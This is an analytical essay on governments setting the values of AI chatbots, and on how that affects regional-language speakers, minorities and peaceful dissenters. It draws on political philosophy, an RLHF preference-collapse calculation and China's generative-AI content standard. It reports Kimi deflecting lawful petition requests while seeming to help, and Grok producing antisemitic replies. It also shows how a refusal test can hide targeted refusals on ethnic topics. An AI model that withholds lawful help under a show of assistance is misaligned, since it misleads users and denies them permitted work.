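# When a State Defines What AI Models Should Value: Minorities, Regional Languages and Dissent

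## How a model is given values, and how a state can set them

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes text in reply to requests. The companies that build these models also train them in what to help with, what to decline and how to write about contested subjects, and some governments now make rules for this training. These rules could affect what help people get. For example, a mother who wants the local primary school to teach in her region's own language might ask a chatbot to draft a petition to the education ministry and plan how volunteers in two towns could gather signatures.

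The model can answer with a draft and a plan, refuse openly, or deflect. When it deflects, it withholds help without openly declining, for instance by saying only that citizens may raise such concerns through official channels. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports deflection by Kimi, a Chinese-developed model. Asked for help organizing a lawful petition in a Canadian city, Kimi produced a detailed framework. When the researchers substituted the names of Chinese cities and changed nothing else, it pointed them to official channels. Deflection is harder to spot than refusal, and a tester who counts only open refusals will score it as help.

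A model may also treat the two parts of the mother's request differently. The draft states an opinion, while the plan for volunteers brings people together. Liu and colleagues use the term "collective-action potential" for how far a request helps people organize rather than only state a view.

The reply she gets depends largely on the model's alignment target, which is the set of values, rules or preferences that its developer trains and configures it to follow. A target is state-defined when a government sets its content.

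### Where values enter a model

A model's values can be influenced at several stages between the first collection of text and the model's reply. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare these stages by who has access to them, what a change costs and how deeply it affects the model.

| Place | Access needed | Computing cost | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth |
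|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of pretraining data | the pretraining process | very high | high | moderate to difficult | fundamental |
| Post-training | the model's weights | moderate to high | moderate to high | moderate | persistent |
| Hidden instructions and filters | the running service | negligible to moderate | low to moderate | easy | superficial |

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from a large body of text that developers have already filtered. Some filters are crude and drop every page from a blocked website, or every page with too many words from a list. Others use a trained classifier, which can remove a viewpoint as well as a name or a date. A model cannot reproduce what it never read unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in the conversation itself. Pretraining also determines whether the model can write the mother's language, which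 is a more basic matter for her than politics. Few actors can intervene at this stage, because a large change means training the model again from the start.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Whoever selects and briefs the raters steers the result. Other methods replace most of the raters with a document. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own drafts against written principles, and the developer uses the results in the next round of training. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason over a set of policies before it answers. Ball and Hackemann point out that rewriting a guideline takes less work than collecting new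 ratings, so written principles make it easier to change what a model is trained to do. The resulting change in the model persists in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, though further training can remove it and cleverly worded prompts can get round it.

Once a model is running, its provider can start each conversation with instructions that the user never sees. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its rulebook that even developers who build applications on a model may not know that such messages exist. These instructions cost almost nothing and take effect immediately, but they are imprecise. The tone of Elon Musk's model Grok changed quickly after edits of this kind, and an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

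Filters are separate programs that check the request before the model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it. *Financial Times* reporters, whose account Ball and Hackemann cite, watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal. An output filter probably caused the replacement.

A filter or hidden instruction affects only the provider's own service, while a limit in the weights of an open-weight model is present in every copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and retrain it. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of limit is at work, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the two in their tests.

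Ball and Hackemann call these techniques "purpose-agnostic tools" because the training that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions will, given other examples, teach it to withhold a historical fact or a political opinion. They think alignment research should continue because models without safeguards would do serious harm, but they worry about who chooses the examples. They define misuse as including, at least, any use that violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. They concede that societies disagree about the line between free speech and punishable hate speech, so this definition settles the flagrant cases but leaves many others open. They also consider the objection that a government bent on censorship can simply ban a model. It can, but people are much more likely to notice a missing service than a change to one paragraph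 of a reply.

### The means a state has

Governments seldom build the leading models, so they mostly work through the firms that do. The simplest way is to pass a law that specifies what a model must or must not produce and sets penalties for violations. Regulators can check compliance by combining technical standards with licensing, as China does. The standards set out how providers must test a model, and the regulator licenses only models that pass.

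A state can also act as a customer. In February 2026 Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of its chatbot for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and possibly have limits on content. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said that the government hoped for a political line in keeping with the monarchy's, but the parties were still settling the details. OpenAI uses post-training, which fits the table above, because retraining a model for each country would cost too much. The public in the Emirates would keep the global version, with adjustments where local law forbids something.

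A state can also supply training data. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The corpus gives developers text that party leaders regard as safe for training. It acts on a model at the deepest of the places listed in the table, and developers may welcome it because large amounts of clean text are expensive to collect.

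A state that owns or controls a model's developer doesn't need most of the other means of setting the model's values. China's internet regulator announced plans in 2024 for a chatbot that follows Xi Jinping's political philosophy, and it doesn't have to compel anyone because it is both the client and the builder. The state and AI companies are also closely linked in the Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, though a stake like that falls far short of control.

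Informal pressure leaves the least evidence for a court or a researcher to examine. Ball and Hackemann give the example of the Trump administration, which has pressed technology companies to align their models with its agenda, for instance by removing instructions on diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that gives in to such pressure may describe the change as its own decision, and outsiders will have trouble proving otherwise.

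### Obeying the law, avoiding content, promoting a doctrine

Government demands differ in how much they take away from the user. A government may ask only that a model obey general law, such as the rules on fraud, defamation and privacy that also bind newspapers and private individuals. The mother's petition is lawful, so this kind of demand does not affect it.

A state may also list content that a model has to avoid. If the list includes anything that harms "national unity", a petition for schooling in a regional language is a borderline case, and a provider that fears a penalty has a reason to make its model avoid borderline cases too.

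Or a government may want the model to promote a doctrine. The mother might then get her draft, but with an added paragraph on every citizen's duty to share one language, or with advice to ask for an evening class instead. She would find this hard to detect because nothing would be missing from the reply.

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a doctrine can become training material. The researchers began with the twelve "core socialist values" of official Chinese doctrine, which include patriotism, civility and the rule of law, and divided them into 50 narrower values. They then used a language model to help draw 257,609 concrete rules of conduct from Chinese sources and two English-language collections. Human annotators checked 36,000 of these rules. Training on examples built from the rules worked better than training on only the names of the values. On a Chinese test of moral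 judgment, the advantage was about 3 percentage points for a small Chinese model and nearly 13 for a small model from the American company Meta. The researchers present this as academic research and do not describe it as a state order.

They also gave seven models a choice between an answer based on one of their Chinese rules, an answer based on a rule from the English-language collections, and a distractor. On drugs, every model chose the Chinese rule nearly every time. On politics, the three Chinese-developed models chose it in 80 to 86 percent of cases and the four American ones in 25 to 47 percent. The figures are rough because the test had only 170 scenarios across six themes, but they suggest that much of such a doctrine is ordinary morality and that the dispute is mostly about the political part.

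In practice these demands overlap, because a general law can contain a list. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user there who asks about gay rights is told that the request breaks the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a country version of ChatGPT to differ in language and tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts. If the law forces an omission, each reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Replies must also label any additions. This policy accepts the list but tries to keep out the doctrine, or at least to make it visible. It applies to the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. In its rulebook, OpenAI only encourages other organizations that deploy its models to do the same, so a version for a government's own use may not be covered.

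### Minorities and dissenters

A minority is a group that is smaller or less powerful than the dominant one and differs from it in language, ethnicity, religion or way of life. In the mother's case, the difference is language. Her region has a regional language, which is one traditionally spoken in part of a state's territory. The state has a standard language, the variety it makes the norm for schools, offices and media. Dissent is peaceful criticism of a government or its official doctrine, or peaceful organizing against either.

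Speakers of a regional language are not always dissenters, and many dissenters belong to the majority. A retired farmer who speaks the regional language and votes for the governing party might ask a chatbot to explain a pension form. A model that works poorly in his language will serve him badly, whatever his politics. An accountant in the capital, who grew up speaking the standard language and belongs to the majority in every respect, might ask for help with a lawful strike against a pension reform. The model may refuse her request even though it works well in her language.

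The mother is harder to classify. She thinks she is asking a ministry for a service, but if official doctrine holds that one nation speaks one language, her petition counts as organizing against it. She is then a dissenter, even though her views haven't changed. In this way, a government that defines a model's values can change which of the two groups a person falls into.

### What companies write when no state directs them

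Without state direction, companies decide what values their models should have. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance is now organized around five values: a model should serve what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open about what it does, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

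The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that give way to context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. A general refusal to help with lawful petitions would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

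This baseline also has weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff across the company can propose changes and dozens have written parts of the text. The company also collects comments from the public, but it keeps final approval, so the mother has no vote there either. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Ball and Hackemann regard the power of such companies as often unchecked, and Grok's tone changed because an owner wanted it to, with no government involved.

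A state can still influence a model's values when a company writes the target. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions line by line and finds the ranking essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root rules. However, the stated purpose of root rules now puts more weight on preventing a model from "violating applicable laws", which can include a ban on discussing a subject as well as a statute against fraud.

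## Arguments for and against letting a state choose the values

Supporters of letting a state choose a model's values argue that someone has to choose them, that companies have no public mandate to do so, that a people is entitled to protect its culture from foreign values, and that a society needs shared norms to hold together. A person can accept all four claims and still doubt that a government should choose the values.

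### The case for state choice

Someone has to choose a model's values because no training method selects them by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, examines methods that seem to avoid the choice, such as having a system infer values from large records of human behavior. Gabriel finds that developers still make the choice when they select the data, because they must decide whose behavior counts and whether to leave out fanatics. What people do also doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. So a government that declines to set a target leaves the decision to somebody else. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) apply this to Denmark, arguing that a national model without its own written principles would at best inherit the norms of the leading developers.

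The objection to companies choosing the values is mostly that they lack the authority to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether a system pursues good objectives from who has the right to set them. Its example is social media, which people found useful but never authorized to govern so much of their lives. Beltoft and colleagues add that large developers design their models for use everywhere, so in practice they aren't fully accountable to anyone. However, this argument only supports governments that have a mandate themselves, and a ruling party that has never faced a free election can't gain one by regulating chatbots.

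A panel of moral experts would not solve the problem either. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether questions of value have correct answers. Nobody can therefore justify a rule to the people who live under it by proving it right. Supporters of democratic choice hope that participation can justify the rule instead, since people may have reason to accept a rule they had a say in, even if they think it mistaken.

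The argument from culture comes from liberal nationalists, who hold that national belonging matters morally but that individual rights limit what a state may do for its sake. David Miller (2017), in *Nation and nationalism*, contrasts this view with authoritarian nationalism, which allows a state to impose a national culture by force. Miller's 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nationalism*, gives a practical reason for national self-determination. Even well-meaning outsiders tend to misunderstand what a group wants or how it ranks its priorities. A foreign developer could easily make this mistake when deciding how a model should advise someone with an elderly parent.

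Yael Tamir, an Israeli political theorist who wrote *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), treats culture as a right of individuals. In her view, people need surroundings that mean something to them, but they may also leave their culture or reform it, and the state shouldn't ban minority cultural expression. If the right belongs to individuals, the mother has it too. A government that claims this right for the nation against American companies can't consistently deny it to a region that claims it against the capital. Most liberal nationalists accept this. According to *Liberal nationalist multiculturalism*, their case for cultural rights extends beyond the majority nation.

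Liberal nationalists also argue that a shared identity makes people trust one another enough to tolerate differences and to pay taxes that help strangers. On this view, even citizens who care little for the nation have a reason to support it. Miller concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the evidence is mixed. That evidence also concerns national identity in general, so it can't show that a chatbot with approved values would create any trust.

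These premises support some public role in choosing a model's values, but they leave open which public body should choose, how many of the values it should set, and whether its rules should bind every model in the country or only the state's own. Gabriel finds it appealing to align AI with a society's own principles of justice if they have the right kind of support, but he thinks this approach has limits. Some oppressive practices are popular, and governing a territory doesn't in itself confer the right to decide how AI is used there. Decent national moralities also conflict with one another. Gabriel adds that advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, but this reason looks weaker since OpenAI began work on a version for the Emirates.

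### Mill on silenced opinion

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that even a government that does exactly what its people want should not have the power to decide which doctrines they may hear. He hoped that nobody still needed to argue against giving this power to a government with interests of its own. He argued that a silenced opinion may be true or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

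Mill also anticipated the argument from cohesion. Rulers may defend a doctrine as useful without claiming it is true, but its usefulness is also open to dispute. In the case of the mother's petition, for example, she and the ministry disagree about whether national unity requires a single school language. A rule that withholds help for the sake of unity assumes the ministry is right.

One reply is that a state-defined target silences nobody, since the mother can write the petition by hand or use another model. Steingrüber and Baum examine when this reply holds. They imagine an AI assistant that won't buy meat because of its values. If the user can easily go to a shop or switch assistants, the assistant doesn't coerce her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce anyone. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, she has lost a real freedom, and the people who set its values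 are responsible.

This test separates laws from most company policies, because a company's rules apply only to its own product, while a licensing law applies to every licensed model in the country. A state that builds a national model adds an alternative if people are free to ignore it. Requiring all models to share the state's values removes alternatives, and a company with a monopoly can come close to doing the same. The reply also works only for people who know they need an alternative, and a user whose question is deflected may not.

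Defenders of state choice can also point out that every government restricts some speech. Mill accepted this. In a later chapter, he would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor but allow punishment for saying the same to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By his argument, a state could therefore forbid models to help with violence but not with a peaceful petition.

### Rawls on lasting agreement

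The American philosopher John Rawls was less concerned with truth than with what free people will agree on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he came to see reasonable disagreement about religion, philosophy and morality as effectively permanent in modern societies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he concluded that only oppressive state power could keep everyone in a society agreed on one full doctrine. He included liberal doctrines, so the same objection would apply to a government that trained every model to promote Mill's philosophy.

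A state can reply that it doesn't need a full doctrine. Rawls himself thought that people with different beliefs could reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same limited political principles for their own reasons. Gabriel proposes looking for such a consensus to guide AI and considers human rights a promising basis, though he notes that people disagree about which rights to include.

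Principles broad enough for everyone may give a model little guidance. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, although their writers disagreed about what the principles meant. Steingrüber and Baum worry that affected people may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". If the state adds detail to make such principles usable, it again imposes values that some people reject. Liberal nationalists similarly argue that political principles alone can't hold a nation together, since citizens who shared nothing else would have no reason to resist absorption by a neighbor with the same principles.

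The complaint is weaker for AI models. A target can include little doctrine and still contain a lot of detail about local law, manners and language. In the test by Wu and colleagues, models disagreed far more on politics than on drugs, which suggests that a state can adapt much of a model's everyday guidance before it reaches disputed topics.

Rawls also allowed for societies that are not democracies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "decent hierarchical peoples", whose rulers follow a religious or similar doctrine that most of the population shares. Such a people can still determine its own future in some form, but its rulers need ways to keep their rule in line with what people believe, such as letting dissenters speak without fear. Even this permissive standard counts against a target that makes models withhold help from peaceful critics.

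### Kymlicka on outsiders and members

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, offers a way to sort the rules a state might write. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may question or change. He thinks liberals can accept external protections that make relations between groups fairer but should reject internal restrictions on basic liberties.

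A small country that requires foreign models to handle its language well is protecting itself against larger markets. If it forbids those models to help citizens question the official history, it is restricting its own people. A single rule can do both. For example, requiring every public-service chatbot to answer in the standard language protects that language from English, but it also prevents a retired farmer who speaks a regional language from getting answers about his pension in the language he speaks best. Classifying such a rule requires checking whose requests it excludes, because the government may mention only the foreign threat when it states the rule's purpose.

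Defenders of restrictions reply that a culture may not survive if its members are free to abandon its traditions. Kymlicka answers that a culture can change its character without ceasing to exist. His example is French-speaking Quebec, which became far less Catholic and traditional from the 1960s onward but remained a distinct society. His answer is weaker when speakers of a small language are switching to a larger one, because the culture itself may disappear. But that risk is a reason to fund schools and collect text in the language, not to ban criticism.

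### The group that loses every vote

Democratic choice seems to answer much of this, because people then live under values they helped choose. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that someone who takes part in a democratic decision is "governed by the majority" and does not govern himself.

Most people can accept losing some votes because they win others. Suppose a country votes on ten questions about its models' values, and each vote splits 80 to 20. If the losses are spread evenly, each citizen loses twice. But if the same fifth of the population always loses, its members lose all ten votes. The published totals are the same in both cases, so they can't reveal a permanent minority. The mother might also be in the majority if only her region voted. A vote can't settle who should vote, because holding it requires a list of voters.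 Steingrüber and Baum call the general difficulty a bootstrapping problem, because a democratic procedure needs justification before its results can justify anything.

Some people trust majorities because they expect them to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this expectation by showing that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum answer that real voters almost never meet these conditions and that the theorem assumes the question has a correct answer. Letting a state define the values of AI models could weaken the case for trusting majorities further, because if most voters learn about an issue from models with the same approved values, their judgments are no longer independent.

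Liberal nationalists admit that a national identity can make some citizens feel second-class, but they argue that the identity can change as minorities take part in public debate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller gives the example of a state ceremony with a traditional religious ritual, which can make room for representatives of other faiths. He also discusses regional self-government, and he thinks a religious majority that votes through severe discrimination has failed to achieve self-determination for the whole nation. The liberal nationalist argument depends on minorities being able to organize and argue. If the values a state sets for AI models make them refuse to help with this, minorities lose the route by which they were supposed to gain recognition.

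Anthropic has already tried letting the public write the principles for Constitutional AI. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this experiment with a collective constitution kept the principles that a majority of participants supported and left minority views aside. The article contrasts this with the view of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake.

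Beltoft and colleagues propose a constitution that records disagreement by marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's text is not worse written. Beltoft and colleagues call it a "diagnosable pathology" when one group's position is the minority view in version after version. Auditors can detect this pattern because each version keeps the minority's text.

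This makes the permanent minority visible but gives it no power. The deliberative body decides whether a provision counts as contested, and the majority may control that body. The researchers simulated their procedure and found that it stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75 percent of the body's members had good intentions. A government that wants to suppress dissent is unlikely to appoint such a body. The simulation is useful evidence about sabotage, but a permanent minority can also lose to people who are sincere.

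### A worked example: 80 percent against 20 percent

Even a fair vote affects users only through training. Suppose the public rates two answers to the mother's request. Answer A refers her to official channels, and answer B contains a draft of the petition. Eighty percent prefer A and 20 percent prefer B.

Developers often turn such ratings into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the score of each answer to the chance that a rater prefers it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard version. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training that uses people's ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, then:

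chance that a rater prefers A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the chance of preferring A by the chance of preferring B gives e^(r(A) − r(B)). Here that ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so A's reward is higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior. The penalty exists because a model that chases reward without limit tends to exploit errors in the scoring. Its weight is β. At the mathematical optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The odds are therefore:

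final odds of A to B = starting odds × e^((ln 4)/β) = starting odds × 4^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the starting odds are 1 and the results are as follows.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | over 99.9999% | about one in a million |

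Public opinion is the same in every row, but changing one technical setting cuts the mother's chance of getting a draft from one in three to one in a million. With no penalty, the best strategy is to always give the more popular answer, even if the vote was 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call the near disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it most affects groups that are underrepresented in the ratings.

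The outcome depends heavily on the even start. If the model begins nine times as likely to write A as B, a penalty weight of 1 produces A 97 percent of the time. If it begins nine times as likely to write B, the same ratings and weight produce A only 31 percent of the time. A model that never writes B at the start will not write it after training at any weight. So a state that supplies the pretraining text can change the outcome without changing the vote. An even start is also unusual in practice. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two small models, the starting models often gave nearly all the probability to one answer.

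The calculation also assumes that the raters mirror the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, treating raters as a random sample of the target population. If recruiters find few speakers of the regional language and support for B falls to 5 percent of the ratings, the model produces A 95 percent of the time with a weight of 1 and 99.7 percent of the time with a weight of 0.5.

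The Bradley-Terry model also reduces everyone's views to one score per answer. It can't distinguish a country where a fifth of the people always want B from one where everybody wavers and chooses B one time in five, even though only the first has a minority. The standard method doesn't record how much an answer matters to a rater either. As *MixDPO* (2026) points out, existing methods usually treat all preferences as equally strong, so the mother's concern for her child's schooling counts the same as a stranger's mild preference for official channels.

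The particular weights are less meaningful than they look, because rewards have no natural unit. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates the strength of the penalty from how decisive the raters are, which some methods combine in a single number, β. A weight of 0.1 may therefore have a milder effect in one laboratory than in another. The formula also describes completed training, but developers often stop earlier, which keeps the model closer to its starting behavior. Xiao and colleagues note that a weight other than 1 may also partly correct errors in real reward models.

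Those researchers also developed a remedy that rewards the model for keeping its answers varied. In theory, the model then reproduces the raters' split exactly. A first version sometimes made a small model repeat one word endlessly, so they limited the remedy to answers that read like natural text. In tests on two small models, the limited version reduced the mismatch with the learned preferences by 29 and 41 percent.

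But proportional answers might be unfair to the mother, who would get her draft on only one try in five even though her request is lawful. If she asked whether the petition was legal, the right answer would not depend on public opinion. Democratic choice addresses the complaint that nobody authorized the target, but minorities still need protection that doesn't depend on their share of the votes.

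### Whether a neutral target is possible

Who chooses a model's values would matter much less if a model could have none. Some governments, including the United States in its purchasing rules, ask for neutrality. Neutrality can mean that a model affects all groups equally or that it applies the same standard to all of them, and these are very different goals.

A model can't affect all groups equally. Kymlicka observes that a state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools and offices in some language. A model can answer in many languages, but it will write some better than others, and someone has to decide how much effort to spend on each. Refusing to discuss a dispute also favors one side. If a model helps neither the mother who objects to a school policy nor the ministry that defends it, the policy stays in place and the ministry loses nothing.

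A moderate answer can also mislead. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that such an answer may conceal several clusters of opinion that rest on incompatible values. A model that recommends an evening class as a compromise between the mother and the ministry may be offering something neither wants. It could describe both positions instead, but someone would still have to decide which positions to include. Beltoft and colleagues argue that hiding who wrote a constitution, and for whom, only makes its bias harder to find.

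Equal treatment is easier to achieve. A model can put the same effort into a petition for regional-language schools as into one against them. Testers can check this by changing one detail in a request and comparing the replies, as Liu and colleagues did with the names of cities. A model that passes is neutral between the two petitioners, but it still sides with people who think citizens should be free to petition. A government that rejects open debate will see this as a foreign value. Such a government is right that the model isn't neutral on this point, but a model that refused both petitions would not be neutral either.

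### What the evidence could check

Much of the dispute depends on facts. If state targets protect culture, models subject to them should get better at local languages and customs, and minorities should benefit too. If the models improve only in the standard language, or if mostly their political answers change, that would support Kymlicka's worry about internal restrictions.

According to the argument from cohesion, people who had to adopt common norms will later trust their fellow citizens and institutions more. On Rawls's argument, agreement will last only as long as the state enforces it. The history of language policy and censorship can help decide between these predictions, though people under pressure may hide their views, so forced agreement can look sincere. If Mill is right, content rules will also suppress true and lawful statements, and users who read only approved answers will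 be worse at explaining the case against those answers.

If companies are as restrictive as governments, audits should find gaps of similar size in models that no state regulates. If the argument about alternatives is right, there should be less harm where users can easily switch to a model with different values. To detect a permanent minority, auditors would have to follow the same groups across many subjects, because an average score can look good while one group loses every time. They would also have to send each request many times, because a single reply can't show whether a model helps the mother one time in five or never.

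## China's technical standard for what models may say

China has turned a broad political duty to uphold the "core socialist values" into scores that a company can test a model against. The duty comes from a regulation that seven government agencies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The scores are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

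### From the 2023 measures to the 2025 standard

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a university or company uses only internally. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines "national unity and social stability". It also bans the promotion of ethnic hatred and requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith or region at every stage, from choosing the training data to running the service.

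Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The capacity for social mobilization is close to what Liu and colleagues call collective-action potential. In practice, regulators apply the Article 17 requirement to nearly every chatbot that the public can use.

The measures contain no numerical requirements. Most of those came in February 2024, when the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards released a technical document, TC260-003. It is in the archive as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The committee reworked it into a draft national standard that May, and the government issued the final version in April 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft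 it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list of drafting organizations includes no ethnic-affairs body and none of China's universities for minority nationalities.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. However, a developer that wants permission to launch must give the regulator its keyword list, test questions and data-labeling rules, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an account of the 2024 draft by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise. A company could in theory ignore the standard, but it would then have little to submit to the regulator.

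### The 31 risks

Everything else in the standard refers back to a list of 31 kinds of risky content.

| Group | Kinds of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, undermining national unity, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, regional origin, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
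| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | badly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance about medicine |

Officially, China urgently needs a safety baseline because generative AI has brought many new risks along with convenience. Most of the list supports this. A regulator in almost any country would want models to avoid defamation and leaks of personal data, and even the first group includes terrorism and pornography. Chinese models also do better than American ones on some measures of safety. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites researchers outside China who found that Chinese models give answers with less violence and pornography and steer users toward self-harm less often.

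The tests give much more weight to the first two groups of risks than to the others, though. The keyword list and the bank of questions that a model must refuse have to cover only those two groups, and Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's top priority. The 2025 standard also dropped TC260-003's instruction to providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves.

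### From training data to a passing score

Before collecting data from a source, a company must sample it, and if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. The phrase mainly covers the first four groups in the table. After collection, the company samples the data again, applies the same limit, and then filters everything it has kept. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

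The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. Each risk in the first group needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what the other 7,500 or more are about.

Assessors then test the finished model with at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. They draw at least 1,000 of them for people to grade and at least 1,000 for software to grade. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

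A separate test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second.

The limit of 15 refusals protects users, because a company that feared punishment could otherwise make its model refuse anything to do with China. The questions a model must answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, customs, history and ethnic groups, with at least 20 on each topic. But the limit applies to the sample as a whole, not to each topic. If a bank of 500 questions contains the minimum of 20 on ethnicity, a random draw of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that refuses all 12 and answers everything else will pass, with a refusal rate of 4 percent. The standard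 also doesn't define refusal, so a lenient assessor could count a deflection as an answer.

The 2025 version also requires the question banks to cover every language that a service supports, which TC260-003 did not. This could help speakers of Tibetan or Uyghur, since companies would have to find out how their models behave in those languages. But it also makes each extra language more expensive to support, and a company can avoid that expense by leaving the language out. For companies that do support Tibetan, the standard sets no minimum number of Tibetan questions and requires no separate Tibetan score, so thousands of good results in Mandarin can hide poor ones in Tibetan.

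### How a complaint about schooling would be classed

If the mother with the petition lived in a Tibetan-speaking part of China, she might ask a chatbot to help her complain that the local primary school has stopped teaching in Tibetan. She could call this ethnic discrimination, which is on the list, but what the list bans is text that discriminates. It would stop a model from insulting Tibetans but would not entitle her to get help with her complaint.

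She has a better argument under Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to prevent discrimination in how they design and run a service. A model that drafts school complaints for Han Chinese parents but not for Tibetan ones seems to break that rule, and Article 18 lets her report it to the authorities. The standard also supports her, because under it a model should answer every question except those that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out banned content.

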